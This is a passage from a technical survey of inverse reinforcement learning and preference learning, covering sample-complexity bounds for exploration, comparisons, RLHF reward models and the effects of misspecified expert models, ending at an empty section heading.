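Both results assume that the learner knows the expert's policy, although Metelli and colleagues extend them to an unknown one. The consistent set depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not how often. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state and step, one answer per state and step is enough, or 500 in the example. An expert who chooses at random between equally good actions takes longer to observe, because some of those actions may be rare.

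### Exploring without a simulator

Few learners can jump to any state they like. In the example of Lindner and colleagues, the learner starts in the middle and has to walk down a path to find out what the path is like. Their algorithm, AceIRL, plans these trips in a loop:

1. For each state, action and step, it calculates how far off its reward estimate could be. This limit shrinks like 1/√*n* after *n* visits.
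2. It treats these limits as rewards and finds the policy that collects the most, which leads to the parts of the environment where it knows least.
3. It follows that policy for a fixed number of runs, and records where each action leads and what the expert recommends.
4. It stops when even the most uncertain policy has a total uncertainty of at most ε/4.

For rewards between 0 and 1, this greedy version needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lindner and colleagues prove the same bound for uniform sampling with a simulator, so not having a simulator doesn't worsen the rate in this analysis.

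AceIRL's bound can grow more slowly with S than the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues because AceIRL has an easier target. Its guarantee covers each reward separately, whereas their lower bound uses a distance between whole sets of rewards, which requires the learner to be right about all of them at once. AceIRL's guarantee also counts only the value lost from the starting state, so the learner can neglect states that are hard to reach. The recovered reward also does not have to stay within a fixed range.

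The full version of AceIRL also predicts how much each policy would reduce the uncertainty, and it explores only policies that could still be optimal. Its bound is the smaller of the greedy bound and

H⁴SA · ε′² / (Δ² ε²),

where Δ is the smallest amount by which a worse action falls short of the best one, and ε′ is the accuracy the learner had reached one round before it stopped. With H = 20 and ε′ = 0.2, this is a fifth of the greedy bound if Δ is 0.1. If Δ is 0.01, it is 20 times larger and doesn't help. The learner therefore gains when the expert's choices are clear-cut.

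Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to reduce its loss to 40% of the largest possible value, averaged over 50 repetitions. In the Four Paths environment, only one of four paths leads to a reward. The Double Chain environment is a standard test of exploration.

| Task | Runs between updates | Uniform sampling with a simulator | Random exploration | Greedy AceIRL | Full AceIRL |
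|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 1,900 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 1,980 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 |

The full version did best among the methods without a simulator, but it still needed more than five times as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator, even though the two have the same worst-case rate. The greedy version was worse than random exploration in Four Paths, and both versions lost much of their advantage when they updated their plans less often. In a small gridworld and in randomly generated environments, all the methods needed about the same number of samples.

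### More states than anyone can visit

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which grows quickly as more details can vary. A corridor of five cells with ten distinct coins has 5¹¹ states, or about 49 million. For a million states, with the other quantities as before, the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues is about 470 trillion samples. Driving a car or flying a helicopter involves infinitely many states, because the states are continuous.

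In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy for large state spaces is to assume a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP. Each state-action pair has *d* known features, and both the reward and the next-state probabilities are weighted sums of those features. The learner then estimates quantities tied to the features instead of a separate value for every state, so the number of samples needed to find a good policy depends on *d* but not on the number of states, S.

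Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that this assumption isn't enough to estimate the consistent set. Even with linear dynamics and an expert who never acts at random, the learner may need to query the expert in every state. A 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues gives a short proof of this result for any distance between sets of rewards.

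In the proof, a run lasts one step and the expert chooses between two actions. The only feature is whether the expert takes the first action, so the reward is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the amount by which the first action is better in every state. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, the two actions must be equally good, so θ is 0. A learner that has seen only the first action can't tell these cases apart until it has asked about every state, so with a million states it needs a million answers, as with the single wanted object among many.

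The 2025 paper extends the result to experts whose suboptimality lies within a known range, and to several broader assumptions about the environment that theorists use to handle large state spaces. The expert's policy causes the difficulty, because assumptions about the dynamics and the reward don't limit how the expert behaves in states the learner hasn't seen. If the learner knows the expert's policy in every state, the 2024 paper gives an algorithm whose number of runs depends on *d*, not S.

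### Judging one reward at a time

The proof also suggests a solution, which is to let the learner tolerate small losses. Suppose each of the million states is an equally likely start, θ is 1, and the expert takes the second action in one state. This reward is inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, but the expert loses only a millionth of a point per run on average, so the learner can ignore that state. The compatibility gap, described earlier, uses this idea. It measures how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under a candidate reward.

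Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the consistent set with a classification problem. The learner is given a reward and accepts it if its estimated gap is at most a threshold. The estimates are PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, they are within ε of the true gap for every reward under consideration. When they are this accurate, a learner with threshold ε accepts every consistent reward, and any other reward it accepts has a true gap of at most 2ε.

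Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the two parts of the gap separately. It estimates the expert's value from the demonstrations. If there is only one candidate reward, the learner can average the total reward of the expert's runs, which requires no assumption about the environment. For 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,200 runs are enough to give an average within 1 of the true value 99% of the time, however many states there are. To handle any reward that is linear in *d* features, the learner estimates the average features of the expert's runs, which takes at most on the order of H³*d* log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations.

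The best possible value under the reward is harder to estimate, because the learner must know where other policies would lead. CATY-IRL therefore explores the environment before it judges any reward. If the number of states is finite and there are only a few candidates, it explores separately for each one. Otherwise it gathers enough information to plan for any reward. The number of exploratory runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, depends on the setting:

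| Setting | Exploratory runs |
|---|---|
| Finite number of states, any reward | (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) |
| Finite number of states, a few fixed rewards | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Linear MDP | (H⁵*d*/ε²)(*d* + log(1/δ)) |

Lazzati and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for the first two rows. So the compatibility gap alone doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states, and a learner that must be able to judge any reward in an unstructured environment needs as many samples as before. Having only a few candidates removes the extra factor of S, but only the linear assumption removes S completely. With H = 20, *d* = 10, three actions, δ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the linear rate is better than the first row's only above about 140 states.

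The linear assumption is also very strong. It requires every action in every state to lead to a blend of the same *d* patterns of next states. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, *d* must be at least the number of states that can follow some action, because blending *d* patterns can't produce more than *d* independent ones. In the corridor, "stay" leads from each of the 25 states back to itself, so *d* is at least 25. With ten coins, it is at least 49 million. The assumption fits environments in which many actions have similarly random effects. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strong for many real applications, and they don't test the algorithm in experiments.

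The learner also gives up some of what a consistent reward guarantees, because a small gap shows only that the expert does well under the reward, and acting on that reward can still lead to bad behaviour. In their example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad soup, which are worth 1, 0.99 and −1, and always eats the muffin. A candidate reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 has a gap of 0.01 and is nearly right. But a reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also has a gap of 0.01. A learner that acts on it serves soup, which is worth 2 less to the expert than the muffin, the largest possible loss. A consistent reward could also be wrong about the cake and the soup, but it would make the muffin a best choice.

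### When the data are fixed in advance

Often the learner has only a record of past runs and can neither explore nor ask questions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that even unlimited data of this kind may not determine the consistent set. Suppose the corridor has a fourth button that nobody in the record ever pressed, so the learner can't tell where it leads. If it leads straight to the coin, an expert who walks instead probably doesn't want the coin much, but if it leads nowhere, the expert's choice not to press it is uninformative.

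They estimate two sets of rewards that the data can determine. The smaller contains only rewards that are consistent with the data whatever the untested actions do, and the larger contains every reward that might be consistent. With one of their algorithms, the true set of consistent rewards lies between the two estimates with high probability.

The 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues applies the compatibility gap to such records when the number of states is finite. The number of recorded runs it needs is of order

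H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε² · *d*_min),

where *d*_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action, at a given step, that the recorded policy can produce. If that combination occurs in one run out of 1,000, the bound is 1,000 times as large as the rest of the formula. The same rate holds for optimal experts and for those with a known range of suboptimality. The paper leaves the combination of fixed data and linear MDPs to future work.

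## Comparisons in place of demonstrations

A demonstration requires an expert to act, often in an environment built for the purpose. A learner can instead show the expert two outcomes and ask which is better. Each reply carries at most one bit, so distinguishing N possibilities takes at least log₂ N comparisons. How close the learner can get to this minimum depends largely on what it knows about the structure of the reward and whether it can choose which pairs to compare.

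### Ranking items in space

Suppose the learner wants to rank 1,000 items from best to worst, and the expert never makes a mistake. If every ranking is possible, there are 1,000! of them, and the learner needs at least 8,530 comparisons. A standard sorting method needs at most 8,977. The number of comparisons needed grows like *n* log *n* for *n* items.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank *n* items to about *d* log *n*. It assumes that each item is a point in *d* dimensions whose position the learner knows, and that the expert prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point that the learner doesn't know. If the items are flats described by rent, size, age, floor and distance from work, then *d* = 5.

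The points equally far from two flats form a hyperplane halfway between them, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If the expert prefers the first flat, the ideal point lies on that flat's side. The hyperplanes of all 499,500 pairs cut the space into regions, each of which corresponds to one possible ranking. For 1,000 items in five dimensions there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ regions, so the minimum falls from 8,530 comparisons to 88. A reward that is a weighted sum of features has the same geometry, except that each point is a set of weights and every hyperplane passes through the origin.

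To get near this minimum, the learner adds items one at a time in random order. Before it compares a new item with one it has already ranked, it checks whether the hyperplane for that pair cuts the region where the ideal point must lie. If the hyperplane misses the region, the earlier answers already imply the result, so the learner doesn't ask.

This eliminates nearly all the questions. With *k* ranked items there are roughly (*k*²/2)^*d*/*d*! regions, and a new hyperplane cuts about (*k*²/2)^(*d*−1)/(*d* − 1)! of them, a fraction of 2*d*/*k*². For *k* = 100 and *d* = 5 the fraction is 0.1%, so the learner has to ask an average of about 0.1 of the 100 possible comparisons for the next item. This average falls like 2*d*/*k* as the list grows, so the total over all *n* items grows like *d* log *n*. Jamieson and Nowak prove this rate for the average over all possible rankings, and some rankings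 may take more.

A learner that receives answers about random pairs gains much less from the structure. In five dimensions, every region has at least five walls, and each wall belongs to the hyperplane of one pair. Without the answer for that pair, the learner can't tell apart the regions on either side of the wall. With answers for a random half of the pairs, the chance of having the answers for all five walls is at most 1 in 32. For a 95% chance, the learner needs about 494,000 of the 499,500 answers. But the two items in a wall's pair are always neighbours in the ranking, so a learner that can tolerate a few swapped neighbours needs far fewer answers.

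### The cost of near-ties

Under the logistic rule from the opening section (the Bradley–Terry model), experts make more mistakes when the two outcomes' scores are closer. Suppose a learner has ten unrelated pairs of outcomes. In nine, the scores differ by 1, and the expert names the better outcome 73% of the time. In the tenth, they differ by 0.1, and the expert is right only 52.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 29 answers are enough for a majority vote to be right at least 95% of the time on one of the nine pairs, and about 2,400 are enough on the tenth.

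A learner that divides its questions evenly among the pairs until it has settled every one asks about 24,000 questions. If it could drop each clear pair after 29 answers, it would ask about 2,660. Zhao and Jun (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. When one of *d* unrelated pairs has a small score difference ε, a common method that always asks about the most uncertain pair needs about *d*/ε² answers, ignoring logarithms, while their method needs about *d* + 1/ε².

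The common method measures uncertainty by the width of a confidence interval, the range in which the true score difference probably lies. Zhao and Jun also consider where the interval is relative to zero. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide but already shows which option is better, while one from −0.1 to 0.2 is narrow but includes zero, so the learner can't yet tell. Under their simplest rule, the learner asks about the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero.

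### An optimal allocation of questions

Zhao and Jun also derive the best way to divide a budget of questions among a fixed list of pairs, if the learner wants to predict the expert's preference correctly in every pair. Let *z* be the difference between the features of the two options, so that the score difference is *z*·θ, where θ is the unknown list of weights. Let λ be the share of questions that each pair receives. The difficulty of the problem is

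ρ\* = min over λ of max over *z* of *z*ᵀH(λ)⁻¹*z* / (*z*·θ)².

H(λ) is an information matrix like those for noisy demonstrations. Each pair contributes its share of the questions times p(1 − p)*zz*ᵀ, where p is the probability that the expert chooses the first option. The numerator is the variance of the estimated score difference for a budget of one question. Dividing by the squared score difference gives near-ties more weight. The older G-optimal designs minimise the largest variance without this division.

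For the ten unrelated pairs, ρ\* is about 447, and the best allocation puts 90% of the questions on the near-tie. Dividing the questions evenly gives 4,010 instead of 447.

The learner can't compute this allocation at the start because it depends on θ. Zhao and Jun's algorithm therefore estimates θ as it goes:

1. It asks a first batch of questions, chosen by a G-optimal design, and estimates θ.
2. It computes the best allocation for the pairs it hasn't settled, asks those questions, and estimates θ again.
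3. It drops every pair whose estimated score difference is above a threshold, halves the threshold, and returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.
4. It asks all the questions from step 2 a second time and uses only the new answers for its final estimate.

The repetition in step 4 is necessary because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers. The number of answers is at most ρ\* times a constant and logarithmic factors, plus terms of order *d*²/κ, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the pairs. These extra terms account for the first batch and for keeping the estimates stable.

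Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. If no score difference is larger than B, every method that is reliable for all θ needs on average at least

8κ_B · ρ\* · ln(1/(2.4δ))

answers, where κ_B is the value of p(1 − p) at a score difference of B. The main term of the upper bound therefore has the right growth rate when B is small. The factor 1/(8κ_B) between them is 0.64 for B = 1 but about 2,750 for B = 10.

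The other terms of the upper bound can be much larger than the main one. For the ten pairs and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 1,490 answers, but the formula for the first batch alone gives more than 1.9 million. Majority voting would settle all ten pairs with far fewer than that. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun replaced this batch with one of 5*d* questions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

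How many extra questions near-ties require also depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun require the right answer for every pair, and they argue that a reward model should rank all the options instead of only picking a winner. But a learner that chooses the worse option in the tenth pair loses only 0.1. If that loss is acceptable, the learner can ignore the near-tie and stop after a few hundred questions.

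### Rewards for reinforcement learning

To find a good policy, a reinforcement learner has to explore its environment and learn the reward. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) separates these tasks. Its learner first explores without any reward, then selects some of the situations and actions it has seen and asks a person whether each action was good or bad in its situation. Each answer labels a single action instead of comparing two, but like a comparison it carries at most one bit.

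The number of questions is of order

H · dim² / Δ²,

ignoring logarithms. H is the number of steps in a run, and dim measures the complexity of the class of possible answer patterns, mainly through its eluder dimension. For a weighted sum of *d* features it is of order *d*. The person answers correctly with a probability of more than 1/2 + Δ. With 20 steps, ten features and a person who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives about 22,000 questions if all constants are 1. If the person is right 55% of the time, it gives 800,000.

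Neither the dynamics nor the tolerated suboptimality ε appears in this formula. The learner asks about the action on which two answer patterns that nearly agree on all earlier questions disagree the most. Over N questions, these disagreements sum to at most about dim · √N, so their average is at most about dim/√N. Since the largest disagreement never grows, it is below Δ for every action after about dim²/Δ² questions. The learner's estimate is then on the correct side of 1/2 for every action it considered, and rounding gives the exact reward. A smaller ε therefore requires no further questions.

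This argument requires the true reward to be 0 or 1 for every action, although Kong and Yang extend it to a few evenly spaced values. It also requires that no action be so ambiguous that the person is only guessing. Rounding can't exactly recover a reward that varies continuously, like the ones in the gambles discussed earlier.

The dynamics still affect how much exploration is needed. With 25 states, three actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, the formula gives about 1.35 billion exploratory runs. Halving ε roughly quadruples this number but doesn't change the number of questions. For large state spaces, the theorem also requires a linear MDP with nonnegative features.

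Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, obtain a similar separation for comparisons. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward for a run, the interface does the following:

1. It checks whether all the rewards that fit the earlier answers give nearly the same score difference between this run and a fixed reference run. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
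2. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare the two runs many times and converts the share of answers into a score difference. For example, 73% becomes 1.
3. It discards the rewards that don't fit the new estimate.

If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward, learning from comparisons takes exactly as many runs as ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. The number of comparisons is of order *d*²/(*α*²*g*²), where *d* is now the eluder dimension of the reward class, *g* is the error the algorithm tolerates, and *α* is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible score differences.

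For single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 0.2. Suppose again that there are 20 steps, three actions and ε = 0.1, so that g is about ε/H. With ten reward features, the formula gives about 100 million comparisons for any number of states, while the number of runs rises from 60 million for 25 states to 2.4 trillion for a million states. Separating the comparisons from the runs therefore saves much human effort when the reward is much simpler than the dynamics. If the reward can be any function of state and action, *d* is the number of state-action pairs, and even with 25 states the formula gives about 6 billion comparisons, far more than the number of runs.

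Comparing complete runs can be much worse, because their scores can differ by up to 20. At that difference, the logistic curve is almost flat, and 1/α² is about 2 × 10¹⁷ instead of 26. The person then answers almost like the error-free expert discussed earlier, whose choices don't show how much better one option is. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine from error-free answers, or when the learner doesn't know the rule that connects scores to mistakes. A learner needs many comparisons to measure the difference between very unequal options, and also to find out which of two nearly equal options is better.

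### Margin and connectivity

Many learners have no choice of questions and must use comparisons that someone else has already collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two properties that determine how much such data can teach. The margin is the difference in score between two options. The connectivity describes how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter on a test set. It is the smallest value, over all pairs of candidate rewards *f* and *g*, of

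(average squared disagreement between *f* and *g* about the compared pairs) / (variance of *f* − *g* on the test set).

Suppose the data compare soups only with soups and cakes only with cakes, and the test set contains equal numbers of both. Adding 10 points to every cake changes none of the comparisons, so the numerator and the connectivity are both zero. The learner can't tell whether the expert prefers soup or cake, however many answers the data contain. Comparisons from the corridor have the same problem if the coin is always on cell 5.

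Weak connectivity is almost as bad. If one comparison in 1,000 is mixed, meaning between a soup and a cake, the connectivity is at most 0.004, because shifting all the cakes by *c* points gives a numerator of 0.001*c*² and a variance of *c*²/4. If half the comparisons are mixed, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the squared error in the score differences is at most of order 1/(connectivity × √*n*) for *n* comparisons and typical reward classes. By this bound, the poorly connected data would need 250,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The bound is probably loose here, since 500 times as many comparisons would provide the same number of mixed ones.

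The error matters only if it is large enough to reverse a preference. For any threshold *k*, the share of test pairs that the learner orders correctly is therefore at least the share with a margin of *k* or more, minus a term proportional to the squared error divided by *k*², so better connectivity helps little if most margins are small.

To test this on real data, the researchers trained four versions of a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested all four on comparisons from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test answers.

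| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (largely about safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (largely about safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but the best connectivity, and it gives higher accuracy than both safety datasets. UltraFeedback, which has large margins and fairly good connectivity, does best, though it also has the advantage of matching the test set. The relationship isn't exact, since HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but about the same accuracy. With only four datasets, the results illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it. Connectivity has the practical advantage that a researcher can calculate it without knowing the true reward.

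### How much choosing the questions saves

In Kong and Yang's simulation, a learner that chose its questions needed about 70 answers to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while one that asked at random needed about 200. The environment was small and the reward was linear, which is close to the theorem's conditions.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested the benefit of choosing questions for neural networks, rather than asking random ones, on 12 simulated robot and maze tasks. Each learner saw 60 comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with simulated answers that followed the logistic rule. They combined five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward with three rules for choosing questions. Only expected information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five. The other two rules, which chose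 the pairs with the most unpredictable answers or the most disagreement among sampled rewards, sometimes did worse than random choice. One reason may be that an answer can be unpredictable because the options are tied, as with the jail cell in the section on choosing environments.

Improving the reward model doesn't always improve behaviour. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the better-chosen questions improved predictions of the simulated expert's answers on most tasks. But the policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well for all the active methods, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

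Zhao and Jun tested a popular rule that always asks about the pair closest to a tie. They built 100 pairs in 15 dimensions, of which 60 were easy and 40 were near-ties that all depended on largely the same feature direction. The rule did far worse than the others on these pairs because it kept returning to the near-ties and learned little about the rest. On real comparisons from HH-RLHF, it started slowly but eventually did about as well as their greedy rule. The greedy rule was more accurate than all five alternatives overall. When Zhao and Jun used the learned rewards to choose the best of eight answers, the greedy rule also came out ahead on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

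### Comparisons against demonstrations

A demonstration is also a choice, but from many more options. One demonstration among 1,000 objects can provide up to 10 bits, whereas finding the favourite through pairwise comparisons takes 999 of them if the learner knows nothing about how the objects are related. If the objects have five known features and are ranked by their distance from an ideal point, not many more than 88 comparisons would typically give the complete ranking, including the favourite.

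Demonstrations and comparisons are even more similar when the expert is noisy. An entropy-regularised expert choosing between two actions follows the same logistic rule as a comparison of their long-run values. A run of 100 such choices therefore carries at most as much information as 100 comparisons. If the learner has no idea which action is better, each choice provides about 0.16 bits when the values differ by 1 and about 0.002 bits when they differ by 0.1. The main difference is that the learner can choose which outcomes to compare, while the expert's behaviour determines which choices appear in a run.

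The human effort required depends on how long each answer takes. Zhou and Biyik consider comparisons much easier to provide than demonstrations, but point out that asking a person thousands of questions is often impractical. If a comparison takes 20 seconds and a demonstration takes 10 minutes, the demonstration is worth the effort only if it gives the learner more information than 30 comparisons. At 0.16 bits per comparison, that is about 5 bits. A run in the corridor with the coin on cell 5 gives far less.

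Comparisons and labels also work when the person can't perform the task. Kong and Yang give the example of a robot learning to do a backflip, which a person can judge without being able to do one. But something still has to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues let the learner ask only about runs it has actually carried out, because people may find artificial ones hard to judge. The learner therefore has to spend time in the environment to get runs for people to compare.

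Asking for a ranking of several runs may be more efficient than asking for comparisons of two. Ranking eight runs gives up to 15.3 bits, and getting that much from comparisons takes at least 16 of them. Under the standard ranking model, a learner can include four copies each of two runs and get four independent comparisons from a single ranking. Wang and colleagues use this method to reduce the number of questions in their theorem, but they doubt that it would work in practice, because a person is unlikely to judge identical copies independently.

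## When the expert or the class of rewards is not as assumed

Demonstrations, comparisons and rankings reveal a reward only if the learner knows how the expert's choices depend on it. The bounds so far apply when the expert either always takes the best action or makes mistakes according to a known rule, and when the true reward is one of the candidates. These conditions rarely hold exactly in practice, and the resulting error ranges from a small extra loss to a completely wrong reward that fits every answer.

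### Reward and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption about the expert altogether. Their argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour depends on a reward and on a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including biases and mistakes.
2. The learner can observe at most the policy, meaning what the expert does in every situation.
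3. A planner and a reward together explain the policy if that planner, given that reward, produces it.
4. For every reward, some planner does this. One planner, for instance, produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

It follows that no observation rules out any reward. A simple example takes two lines:

- An expert who maximises R takes the action with the highest R.
- An expert who minimises −R takes the action with the lowest −R, which is the same action.

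An expert that walks to the coin in the corridor may like coins and maximise its reward, or dislike them and minimise its reward. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish the two, because both experts follow it everywhere. If the expert is a minimiser, Amin and Singh's tournaments would identify its worst state as its best. More environments therefore remove experimental unidentifiability but not this ambiguity.

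When the planner is also unknown, preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes them. Any pair that explains the policy can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But adding a few lines of code to the policy is enough to produce a useless pair, which is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. One such pair has a planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero. Another has a planner that maximises the immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't separate R from −R either.

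The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the true pair is more complex with informal arguments, and offer it as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the true pair in one letter.

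### What rules out the strange planners

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring rewards with the help of normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that don't come from observation alone. People must share some of these, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Assuming that the expert is more likely to pursue its reward than to avoid it is enough to exclude the minimiser. Less absurd planners are harder to exclude. For example, someone who never starts a tax return may dislike the work, or may want it done and procrastinate.

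One approach, used by Evans and colleagues, is to list plausible biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Another starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. The first can work if the person's real biases are on the list, and the second if the real planner is near the starting point, but behaviour alone can't confirm either condition.

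The known task rewards of Amin and colleagues also help, because an expert who minimises its total reward would reveal itself by avoiding a large task reward. But the learner still can't tell an expert who values the coin at 2 from one who values it at 1 and always overestimates it by 1.

A learner could also examine how the expert reaches its decisions. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be inferring from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but she calls in either case. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show which calculation she was making, provided that its variables meant what their names suggested.

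### Which errors in the expert model are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact condition for when a learner's wrong assumption about how the expert plans is harmless. The condition depends on which rewards count as equivalent, for example those with the same best policies. The error is harmless if and only if, for every reward R, the real expert acts exactly as the assumed expert would with some reward equivalent to R. The result covers only errors that never produce behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model, and it assumes unlimited data.

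The consequences of this condition depend on the model of the expert. The first model is a perfect expert who chooses with equal probability among all the best actions. If rewards count as equivalent when they have the same best policies, equivalent rewards produce identical behaviour under this model. No real expert who differs from the model can then satisfy the condition, so the model has no harmless errors of this kind.

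The noisy model does better, as long as it values each action by assuming optimal actions afterwards. The learner then finds the best policy from any expert who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often, even if the expert's mistakes follow a completely different rule from the one the model assumes.

But that policy may be best only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Suppose an expert values a coin at 1 and a gem at 5, and always makes the right choice 90% of the time, whatever the objects are worth. It chooses between the coin and nothing in one room, and between the gem and nothing in another. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a value of ln 9, or about 2.2, for both objects. It behaves correctly in both rooms, but is indifferent between the coin and the gem in a third room that contains both.

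A wrong β is the only error in the noisy model that leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, because it amounts to multiplying the reward by a constant. This also requires the expert's real β to be the same in every state. If an expert concentrates harder near a cliff, the learner will infer a stronger preference than the expert has.

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong order of rewards. Suppose an expert with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between a small coin one step away, worth 1, and a large coin ten steps away, worth 2. The discounted values are 0.9 and 0.70, so the expert chooses the small coin slightly more often. A learner that knows the small coin's value but assumes γ = 0.99 must value the large coin at 0.87 to explain this. If both coins are one step away, the learner wrongly takes the small one.

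*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* extends this analysis from equivalence to degrees of error, and concludes that a very mild mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. This is easiest to see when the expert's choice of action hardly affects the reward. If going right is worth 0.004 more than going left, an expert with β = 1 goes right 50.1% of the time. If a habit lowers this to 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite reward, which is an error of 1 on the distance scale from 0 to 1 described earlier.

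### Experts who lose a limited amount

Villin and colleagues avoid such reversals by assuming that the expert acts exactly as if it had a slightly different reward, which is the same in every environment. The loss from transferring the learned reward is then at most a constant times the sum of the usual error, which shrinks with more demonstrations, and the expert's own largest loss in any available environment.

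If the learner is wrong only about β, the expert's loss grows at most with the square of the relative error. In the earlier example with environments A and B, if the learner assumes β is 1, this extra loss is at most 0.002 when the true β is 1.1 and at most 0.008 when it is 1.2.

However, when runs are long, the theorem requires the two rewards to be extremely close. Their weights may differ by at most 1/(βL(L + 1)), where L is the length of a run and the features have length at most 1. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the maximum difference is 1/202,000, so if the true weights have length 1, the theorem doesn't cover a β that is wrong by more than 0.0005%. The real tolerance may be much greater, because this condition comes from the same limit on curvature that made the warm-up bound so large.

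*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared limit on how much value they lose under the true reward, without modelling their mistakes. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

Suppose there are two doors whose rewards add up to 1, and the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. One demonstrator opens the better door 60% of the time and so loses 0.08 on average. If the learner knows that this demonstrator loses at most 0.08 on average, it can conclude that the first door's reward minus the second's is between −0.133 and 0.2. A second demonstrator, who opens the better door 90% of the time and is known to lose at most 0.02 on average, narrows the range to between −0.022 and 0.2. The learner then knows that the second door is at most 0.022 better than the first,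 although neither demonstrator is perfect.

Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set of possible rewards if the limit on its loss is less than the share of time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. This is because a reward spread evenly over the visited pairs makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. If they visited 20 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 30% of its time on other pairs, it loses 0.3/20 = 0.015 under that reward, so a limit below 0.015 rules the reward out.

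They also prove that finitely many demonstrators can be enough to recover the rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. This requires varied demonstrators and nearly exact limits. Limits that are too generous leave too many rewards, while limits that are too strict exclude the true one. If the learner in the example assumed a limit of 0.04 for the first demonstrator, it would conclude that the advantage is at most 0.1, when it is 0.2. The learner would have no sign of the mistake, because a constant reward fits any demonstrator, so the set of possible rewards never becomes empty.

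### Experts of unequal reliability

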